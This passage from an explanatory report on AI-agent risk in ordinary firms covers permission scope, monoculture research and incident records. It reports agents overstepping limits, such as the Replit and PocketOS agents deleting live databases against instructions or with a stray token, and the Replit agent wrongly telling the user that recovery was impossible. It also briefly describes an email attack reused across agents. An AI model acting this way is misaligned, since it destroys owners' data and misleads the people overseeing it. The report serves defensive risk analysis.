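Here severity is the cost for each affected record, and reach is a number of records. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that the agent damages everything within its reach, for instance by deleting it, and that each damaged record costs £10 to put right. With 1,000 records in reach, the expected harm is:

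0.001 × £10 × 1,000 = £10 a month

If later grants bring 200,000 records within reach, it becomes:

0.001 × £10 × 200,000 = £2,000 a month

The model has not changed, so repeating the developer's tests would reveal nothing new. A better model could hardly make up the difference either. To bring the expected harm back to £10, the monthly probability of failure would have to fall 200-fold, to 0.0005%. Replacing Gray Swan's worst model with its best, a 78-fold improvement, might not be enough. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a low probability would take 600,000 months without a failure, whereas restricting the agent to 1,000 records could take an afternoon.

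The average also understates the problem for a small firm. In this example, an average cost of £2,000 a month represents a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing £2 million, which adds up to about a 6% chance over five years. A firm of 40 people might not survive that loss, though it could absorb one of £10,000.

The formula has limits. Reach matters little for everyday slips, because an agent that bills one customer for twelve cases instead of ten damages one invoice, however many it could have changed. Reach does matter for mass deletion, theft and errors that repeat until somebody notices. The three factors can also affect one another. Extra permissions raise the probability because they give the agent more ways to go wrong and give attackers more reason to target it. Good backups, though, lower the severity without changing the agent's access.

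### When agents used access they should not have had

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, by describing what he wanted to a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. Replit kept test data and live data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent's permission to experiment also let it delete the real records. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible, but he got the data back.

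Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company then separated the test and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, and for most apps it reads that database through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as removing a column, still reach live data when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could delete data and waits for the user's approval. A user in a hurry could still approve the loss of a column of customer addresses, but the agent can't delete it alone.

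The clearest case from 2026 is that of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in a test environment on 24 April. The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the live database, which also erased the backups stored with it.

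The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data.

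Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says that narrower tokens existed. According to Abdelwahab, the set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and the "path of least resistance" gave this token access to the whole account. The difference matters little to a small firm, because a safer option won't protect the data if a busy founder doesn't notice it. Abdelwahab also admits that a deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while the route the agent took had no such delay. Railway has since added a delay to that route.

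Large companies make the same mistake. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a service interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon disputes this. It says that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer enquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

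Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same interruption. This supports limiting agents' access, because the harm required both a bad action and a role that allowed it. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that this review was not mandatory before.

Less is known about a reported incident at a television production. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. If the report is accurate, the affected company was much more like an ordinary business than Amazon is.

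### When thieves used an agent's access

An agent's permissions can cause harm even when the agent does nothing wrong. Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, answered visitors on business websites and connected to each business's customer records, often in Salesforce. According to Salesloft, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

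*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the thieves used these tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

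One of them was the internet security company Cloudflare, which used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the connection also gave access to the text of its customer support cases. A thief first logged in on 12 August, spent several days learning how the records worked, and copied that text on 17 August in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or tokens into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

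Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. The thief had deleted the export job, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the events from the remaining logs. The wholesaler has nobody who could do that. In a Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, reported by Security Management, organisations with 100 to 250 employees were 72% less likely than those with over 1,000 to identify an attack on their accounts. Sophos sells security products, but it is plausible that firms without security staff notice fewer attacks.

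A breach in April 2026 at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, closely resembles the case of the clerk's assistant. A Vercel employee had connected a consumer AI product from Context.ai to a work Google account. According to Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, Context.ai said the employee had granted it "Allow All" permissions. An attacker who had broken into Context.ai used the connection to get into Vercel. Trend Micro found that the attacker took about two months to get from an infected computer at a supplier to Vercel customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords.

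These cases are better evidence that access is often too broad from the day someone grants it than that it accumulates slowly. SaaStr's agent could delete live data within nine days of the start of the project. Crane's token had far more power than its original job required. That counts against the normal-technology view's expectation that firms will widen an agent's access gradually as it proves reliable. But companies publish reports about failures, so a firm that started its agent on read-only access and extended it carefully would have had nothing to report.

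### What the permission surveys can show

The most quoted figure comes from Teleport, which sells access-control software. In December 2025 it surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* reports that 76% of organisations that gave AI broad permissions had experienced an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave it only the permissions a task needed. The first share is about 4.5 times the second, but this does not show that each organisation with broad permissions had 4.5 times as many incidents.

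Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across the whole sample, 59% had experienced or strongly suspected an incident. If every respondent belonged to one of the two groups, that rate would mean about 146 gave broad access and 59 narrow access. Allowing for sampling error in groups of that size, the true ratio would be between about 2.5 and 8.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. A company that uses AI for more work will probably grant it more access and also have more incidents. Careful companies may both restrict access and prevent incidents in other ways. A security chief may also judge permissions too broad because an incident has just happened, while one at a company with identical permissions and no incident considers them appropriate. Teleport found that access predicted incidents better than anything else it measured, but these explanations could still account for that result.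 A convincing test would restrict access for a randomly chosen half of a company's agents and compare how many incidents each half causes.

*Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports a survey by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm. Only 33% of agents had least-privilege access, although 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. The survey also found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended role, including 29% who reported a measurable effect on the business and 36% who caught the action just in time. Cequence sells security software, and the article gives no sample size, so the survey does not establish how common excessive access is. Still, the gap between the 33% and the 94% suggests that a manager's confidence is less reliable than checking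 the agents' settings.

Neither survey is much use for estimating the wholesaler's risk. The smallest companies in Teleport's survey had more than twelve times as many employees as the wholesaler. The individual cases are better evidence that access matters, because they show which permission made the damage possible.

### Narrower and shorter access

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own account. The firm can then see in the log what the agent did, and can switch it off without locking out an employee or stopping the web shop. Vakulov recommends treating agents as separately managed identities and giving them temporary credentials for sensitive work, a practice known as just-in-time access. When a restaurant disputes an invoice, the wholesaler's agent would ask for permission to change that invoice, and ordinary software would check that a complaint existed and grant permission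 for ten minutes. The agent could then change only that invoice instead of every invoice on file.

Short-lived access works well against forgotten permissions and old stolen tokens, but does little to stop an agent from misusing a permission while it is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the copying at Cloudflare took three minutes, so a one-hour token would have allowed either. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its connected services every week, but the thief copied the cases less than five days after first logging in. A firm that has to choose would therefore gain more from restricting what a token can do than from shortening its life.

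Railway now offers agents a connector with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed list of actions. An agent can still use a permitted action on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent with such a list can't "go rogue". The 48-hour delay before deletion is more dependable protection because it works whatever the reason for the mistake.

In a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls, 74% of organisations said that software and AI agents needed standing access to meet uptime targets, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. The O'Reilly article on standing access also cites a January 2026 survey of 500 American security practitioners by CyberArk, which sells access controls too. Only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access for powerful accounts, and 91% said that at least half of the access those accounts had was always on.

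Businesses have some practical reasons to keep an agent's permissions standing. A customer may write at midnight, when nobody is there to approve the agent's actions. Software that issues temporary permissions can also fail, and if every action depends on it, order processing stops. Automated systems that publish new code have relied on long-lived access tokens for years, and changing them takes skilled work that a small firm would have to pay for.

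An agent can have access at all hours without having access to everything. The wholesaler's agent could keep a standing permission to read the orders mailbox and answer questions, and need temporary permission only to change an invoice. If the system that grants temporary permissions failed overnight, customers would still get replies and a few corrections would wait until morning. A daily limit would also help. If the accounting package let the agent change at most 20 invoices a day and the office manager reviewed the list each evening, a repeated error could affect 20 invoices before someone could catch it. If nobody looked for a month, it could affect several hundred.

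If each permission has an end date, it lapses unless its owner renews it, so nobody has to act to remove it. The one-page inventory of agents could have a column for these dates. Before deleting an old account, the firm can suspend it for a few weeks to see what stops working, though this can miss jobs that run only once a year.

All of this depends on the software offering the necessary settings, and a firm with a ready-made agent may find only "allow" and "don't allow". Even a carefully restricted token may be stored on the vendor's servers, where the wholesaler can't check how well the vendor protects it or how many other firms' tokens are there too.

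## What happens when many firms rely on the same models

The Drift theft was a common-cause failure. It may have affected more than 700 organisations because one vendor held all their tokens. Firms can share a model just as Drift's customers shared a token store. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The analogy is with a region that plants a single crop, where one disease can ruin every farm.

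### Four ways to fail together

The simplest shared failure is an outage, in which the model stops responding. The wholesaler's orders mailbox fills up, and so does every other mailbox that depends on that model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long outage at HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers. Everybody notices an outage immediately, and the damage depends mostly on how long it lasts and whether staff can still do the work by hand.

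A model update is harder to spot. Suppose the old model always looked up the delivery note before it reduced an invoice, and the new one tends to accept the customer's claim without checking. The wholesaler has changed nothing, but its earlier tests no longer apply, and neither do those of any other firm whose agent received the update. Vendors can also change many agents at once without updating the model, as Anthropic did in August when it changed the default approval mode for new Claude Code sessions.

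Attackers can reuse a flaw. An email that tricks one agent into revealing trade prices may well work on others with the same model, and an attacker can perfect it on a subscription of their own before sending it to thousands of firms. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show why this makes a widely used model an attractive target. If the attack costs the same to develop however many firms it works on, the reward grows with the number of firms while the cost does not. (Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own names.)

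The last shared cause is an error of judgement, where the model misreads the same kind of case wherever it occurs. It might treat a certain style of credit note as a new charge. Such an error has no start date and sets off no alarm. Each firm sees one odd invoice a month and blames the customer's paperwork, and nobody can see that 5,000 firms have the same problem.

### How far firms share suppliers

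Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents run on three model families. They counted products, so an agent with ten customers weighs as much as one with 10,000. Each family also includes several models, so agents that share a family may use different models.

Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also found that a few vendors dominated résumé screening, though a vendor may adapt its algorithm for each client. These findings concern large organisations and a specialised product. They and the count of 30 agents can't show what share of ordinary firms' agents would stop, or go wrong, if one developer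 made a mistake.

A firm may not know which suppliers it shares with others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and the business that uses it may never hear about risks that arose earlier. Suppliers keep some of this information confidential. They may also be unaware of a risk they have created, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' components work together. The wholesaler could buy one agent from its integrator and another inside its accounting package, keep the second as a backup for the first, and discover during an outage that both run on the same model.

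Firms can share more than a model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests checking whether agents have the same underlying model, similar extra training from developers, and similar instructions. These checks are meant for agents that work together, but they also apply to agents at separate businesses. Two customers of Microsoft's sales agent share the model and the instructions, because Microsoft supplies both. Two wholesalers whose integrators chose the same model but wrote their own instructions share less, so an unusual email could mislead one agent but not the other.

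### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that both can buy. The two firms' staff make mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list.

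For example, suppose three candidates are worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The example uses the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

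| The firm's choice | If its rival relies on staff | If its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on staff | £12,415 | £12,288 |
| Use the algorithm | £12,766 | £12,358 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each ends up with £12,358, which is less than the £12,415 they would have had if both had relied on their staff. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second, because it gets the runner-up from a shared ranking that may be wrong. If it had its own list, it would judge the remaining candidates afresh and could hire a good one whom its rival had misjudged.

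Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that will leave them worse off. The theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

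The theorem proves only that such an algorithm exists, so such algorithms may be rare and the loss may be small. In the example, each firm loses £57, or about 0.5%. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%, sharing it would leave both firms better off. The effect also requires firms to compete for the same limited thing. Two wholesalers compete this way when their agents choose which new restaurants to pursue, but not when the agents correct each firm's own invoices.

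### Why more firms do not dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee's main result concerns faults and does not assume that firms compete. They split the harm each agent does in a given period into two parts. The first is a common shock, which occurs with probability p and adds M to every agent's harm. The second is harm from the agent's own errors, which is independent across agents and averages μ.

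They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The symbol τ sets how many cases count, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, their independent errors average out, and the expected shortfall of the harm per agent tends to:

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding firms cannot bring the result down. (The formula holds when p is no greater than 1 − τ, which means that the whole shock falls within the worst cases.)

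Suppose that M = 100, p = 0.01, τ = 0.95 and μ = 1. The expected loss is Mp + μ, or 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. The average in the worst 5% of cases is:

100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 21

Over 100 typical months, the average firm loses 1 in each of 99 months and 101 in the month with the shock, for an average of 2 a month. The worst five months are the shock month and four ordinary ones, so their average loss is (101 + 4 × 1)/5 = 21.

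If each firm instead has an independent 1% chance of losing the extra 100, the expected loss per firm is still 2. But with many firms, about 1% of them take that loss in any given month, so the average loss stays close to 2 even in the worst months. The next table compares the two cases, counting each firm's loss from small independent errors as exactly 1.

| Number of firms | Worst-case average, independent failures | Worst-case average, one shared failure |
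|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 21 |
| No limit | 2 | 21 |

The wholesaler might not care, because its own risk is the same whether it fails alone or along with everyone else, as the first row shows. An insurer that covers 10,000 such wholesalers cares a great deal, because its worst months cost nearly ten times as much when the failures are shared. A bank that lends to them and an integrator that has promised all of them help within a day are in a similar position.

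These numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the parameters in their paper are too, and they call fitting the model to data on real deployments the central open problem. The formula does not help estimate whether a harmful update happens once a year or once a century.

The formula also assumes that the shock hits the average agent at full strength, but the actual strength depends on how firms have set up their agents. Suppose a faulty update makes agents cancel invoices, but daily limits on changes cut the average damage to a tenth. M then falls from 100 to 10, and the worst-case average falls from 21 to 3. This somewhat supports the normal-technology view that differences between firms will keep failures small. But most customers of a ready-made agent probably keep the vendor's limits, so their setups would differ much less.

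### How alike the models' mistakes are

Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, so the same error of judgement can affect firms that use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and usually had more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

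Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm the difference was only about two percentage points after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the business software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

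These results affect a popular safeguard, using a second model to check the first. Suppose the wholesaler also has another developer's model read each complaint, and sends the case to the office manager whenever the two models disagree. If both give the same wrong answer, the manager won't see the case. On Helm, that would have happened in 60% of the cases where both models erred. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and found that the graders marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves.

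The models in the study are now old, and exam questions are very different from disputed deliveries. A more basic objection is that a shared mistake may come from the question itself, just as two students who have never met may both fall for the same trick question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others and some wrong answers to be more tempting. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now seemed to agree slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the original study.

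Jo and colleagues do not conclude that models are independent. Their method estimates each question's difficulty from the models themselves, so it treats a blind spot they all share as a hard question. They demonstrated this with 40 prediction programs of one type, which they expected to behave alike. The programs seemed almost unrelated when analysed without other types, but the similarity appeared once other types were included for comparison. The same happened with OpenAI's models on Helm. So the analysis can't settle whether the leading models are alike or the questions are hard.

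The same number of firms fail at once whichever explanation is right. If every model misreads a certain credit note, every firm that receives one has a problem, whether the models resemble each other or the note is confusing. But the explanation does affect the remedy. If only one developer's models make the mistake, a firm can avoid it by changing developers, but if the note would confuse any model, it is better to send such notes to a person.

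Instructions also make some difference. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the instructions. It found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the instructions produced some variety even in a single model's predictions. Firms that write their own instructions should therefore fail together somewhat less often than tests of the models alone suggest, though firms that buy a ready-made agent don't get this benefit.

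### What one vendor's screening did to job applicants

Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Bommasani and colleagues studied decisions about real people. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The records covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like that employer's existing staff. It rated applicants who scored below 0.5 as "not recommended", and the employer was then unlikely to consider them further. About 42% of applications received that rating.

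The employers mostly had different models, but one vendor had built them all from the same set of games. Applicants could play only once every 330 days, so several employers often judged a person on the same results. Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants failed everywhere they applied with how often they would have if each employer's decision were independent. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% failed at all four, while independent decisions at the average failure rate would have produced about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% failed at all ten, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

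In a simulation, 495 of the vendor's models scored 939 of the applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so nobody failed them all. But real people apply for a limited range of jobs. When the simulated applicants applied only for jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

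Across all of the vendor's positions, Black applicants passed often enough to satisfy the usual American test for discrimination, which requires each group to pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed that test for Black applicants. A vendor that checks only its average across all customers can miss harm at particular firms, and the same could be true of a vendor of agents.

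The result on repeated rejection is less conclusive than it looks. Some applicants may have been weaker, and careful employers with no vendor in common would have rejected them repeatedly too. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections fitted the pattern of independent decisions. But the economists had deliberately made those applications equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every company to reject. The figure for ten applications also comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere. And scores from games may differ from a language model's judgements. The study is still good evidence that customers of one vendor can make linked decisions even when each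 has its own model, but it doesn't show how much of the link came from the vendor and how much from the applicants.

### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the problem, although Raghavan had earlier helped to prove that a better algorithm can leave firms worse off. Rejecting one applicant leaves the place open for another. If ten firms each have one job and 12 people apply, two go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by the first firm may still be hired by the second, because the first firm's runner-up may be the best candidate left. Sharing an algorithm can therefore change which applicants go without a job, but has no obvious effect on the number who do.

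Some applicants even gain when firms all use the same model. Hedden and Raghavan cite a model by Peng and Garg in which every firm ranks applicants the same way, so anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets offers from all of them and can take the job they like best. In a job market that Kim and colleagues simulated with real résumés, successful applicants also got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, although the firms were less likely to hire the strongest people.

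Hedden and Raghavan also argue that the losses are limited. If firms can choose freely between a shared algorithm and their own methods, a firm that spots good candidates others have overlooked will profit from hiring them. They cite a proof that when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total, and they expect the real loss to be much smaller.

This is a good reply about hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, but it does not apply to faults because the number of wrong invoices can grow. If a faulty update makes 5,000 agents overcharge their customers, no other firm's customers get a matching discount. The ceiling also depends on firms knowing they have a choice and being able to act on it. A wholesaler whose accounting package comes with an agent has little chance to choose a different model.

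The strongest practical argument for sharing is that a supplier can fix a shared fault once for everyone. Railway added its deletion delay for all its customers, including those who had never thought about the risk. If 5,000 firms had each built their own agent, each would have had to find and fix its own mistakes, and many never would have. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to find when it comes from one algorithm than when it comes from dozens that interact.

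A shared model could also make rare errors easier to find. An error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would not show up in the wholesaler's daily sample, but a vendor whose customers together run a million tasks a day would have about 100 examples every day. The vendor benefits only if somebody recognises the errors and reports them, and Microsoft, for instance, does not routinely read customers' prompts. The fix also reaches every customer at once, so a careless one can create a new shared fault.

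The objection to sharing that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared algorithm may stop looking for something better. For example, many wholesalers' agents might rely on the same record of suppliers' performance. If a new glassmaker delivers late twice, every agent drops it, and nobody learns that the delays were bad luck. With separate records, some wholesalers would have kept buying and found out. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups with separate information identified the better of two options more reliably than one large group that shared everything. This loss would be very hard to detect because no firm would have a failure to report.

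### Whether several suppliers would help

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. The obvious way to do this is for firms to spread across several models. In their formula for irreversible harm, halving the share of agents exposed to a common shock halves the extra risk from that shock. This assumes that the other agents face no such shock, but in practice they would use another supplier's model, which can fail too.

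Suppose that in the earlier example several suppliers have equal shares of the market, each has an independent 1% chance of a fault, and each fault costs that supplier's customers 100 apiece. The table shows losses averaged across all firms.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one fails | Average loss if exactly one fails | Average in the worst 5% of cases | Average in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
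| 1 | 1% | 101 | 21 | 101 |
| 3 | 3% | 34 | 21 | 35 |
| 10 | 10% | 11 | 12 | 15 |

Going from one supplier to three makes shocks about three times as frequent and a third as large, so the expected loss stays at 2 and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases stays at 21. In the rarest cases, the loss falls by about two-thirds. Diversification is therefore most useful to those who fear a single event too large to absorb, and it would do little for an insurer worried about its average bad year. The gain is much larger with ten suppliers, but the market for leading models is far from having ten equal suppliers.

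The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that suppliers fail independently. How far that is true depends on the cause:

| Shared cause | Would a different supplier help? |
|---|---|
| Outage | Usually, unless both suppliers depend on the same cloud provider |
| Model update | Yes, because developers update their models separately |
| Reusable flaw | Often, though some attacks may work on several models |
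| Common error of judgement | Least, because good models tend to make similar mistakes |

Kim and colleagues' simulations illustrate the last row. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interviews. When the 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% still got none. Most of the improvement came from no longer sharing a single model, and it mattered much less whether the different models came from one company or several. The firms made their best hires when each used one of the newest and most accurate models, even though those models made similar mistakes, so a firm should not accept a clearly worse model just to be different.

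The variety among available models may also be limited. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied cases where many models are equally accurate, so an organisation could in principle choose among them to avoid rejecting the same people. They argue that these models may all classify some of the same qualified people as risky. If so, a lender that changed models would keep turning down those customers.

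A ready alternative is more useful against an attacker. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes how an organisation with several equally accurate models can switch to another, without training a new one, when an attack defeats the first. It also finds that revealing more models gives an attacker more information about their training data. The wholesaler would face a related problem, because a second agent would need its own access to the orders mailbox, and thieves could then steal that access from either vendor.

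A firm that wants a backup model would also have to take on the extra testing itself. An integrator can connect the wholesaler's agent to two models and switch between them during an outage, but the second model needs the same testing as the first, and again after every update. With 1,000 trials, that adds 33 hours of checking each time. If the office manager tests only the main model, the wholesaler will be relying on an untested one during an outage.

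Much of the benefit of choosing a less popular model would go to others. If the wholesaler chooses one, insurers and lenders lose slightly less in the worst month, but the wholesaler's own chance of a bad month stays the same. Each firm has good reason to pick the model with the best results, and since other firms see the same results, many will pick the same model.

A small firm has cheaper ways to avoid failing at the same time as others. If its contract allows, it can delay an update for a week while other firms find the faults, though this works only as long as most firms don't wait. It can set limits in ordinary software, such as the cap of 20 invoice changes a day, which will hold whichever model the agent uses. It can also have a clerk handle a few complaints by hand each week. The clerk would keep the skill needed during an outage, and could notice if the agent began to settle the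 same kind of complaint differently.

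## Whether failures in ordinary firms could add up to a catastrophe

So far, agents in ordinary firms have mostly done damage that people could repair within days. A catastrophe would be a breakdown that stopped payments, power or food deliveries across a country for weeks, or a permanent loss of people's ability to direct their own affairs. Nothing in the public record comes close to either, but that record is short and has large gaps.

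### The record of harm so far

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. A Claude model sorted the reports and the researchers checked the results by hand. They confirmed 344 cases that affected businesses, and in 188 of these an AI system harmed an organisation with no attacker involved.

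Deletion was the most common kind of damage, with agents wiping databases, files or code in 65 cases. Agents took a service offline in another 30 cases, exposed data or passwords in 22, and directly cost somebody money in 19. In 23 cases the damage was invisible at first, for instance because an agent had invented records and passed them off as real. The financial losses were small for everyone except the victims. In three cases, agents stuck in a loop ran up bills of $47,000.

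These counts are rough. The categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some cases rest on complaints that users posted on GitHub. In another, 3.7 million Sears customer records were publicly accessible, which sounds more like a badly secured database than an agent doing damage.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, were stricter. They used AI agents to check 253 reports against the most detailed source available, corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two said that an agent had wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show, apparently the case Tom's Hardware had reported, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

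In 199 of the remaining cases, an action the agent chose caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Most were researchers' demonstrations or developers' tests, but 72 did real damage, 62 of them without an attacker. The agents usually did what their task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that ran on the live database. Coding agents accounted for 67 of the 199 cases and customer-facing agents for only five, so the record contains very little about agents like the wholesaler's.

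Cases without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Nearly a third of those 90 cases came from developers' own evaluations, so the rise is partly due to developers publishing more.

Attackers play a larger part in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) than in Wang and colleagues' collection. The registry has 487 entries dating back to 2022. In 81 of them, a generative AI system acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of those 81, 44 were attacks and 34 had no adversary. Much of the difference between the two collections probably comes from their inclusion rules, because Wang and colleagues left out cases in which the agent's owner was the attacker. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

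No collection of incidents can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to use their counts that way. They also give each event one entry however many victims it had, so a theft from 700 firms counts the same as one deleted inbox. Their sources contained too little information about financial losses to analyze. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions of an incident exclude harm that could have happened but did not, so collections may also leave out near misses.

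The overlap between incident databases gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, compared entries with "agent" in the title from two public databases. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six incidents appeared in both, so together they list 30. If the databases had found their cases independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53. The true total is probably higher, because both databases tend to find the same well-known cases and, since they rely on public reports, miss any incident that nobody reported.

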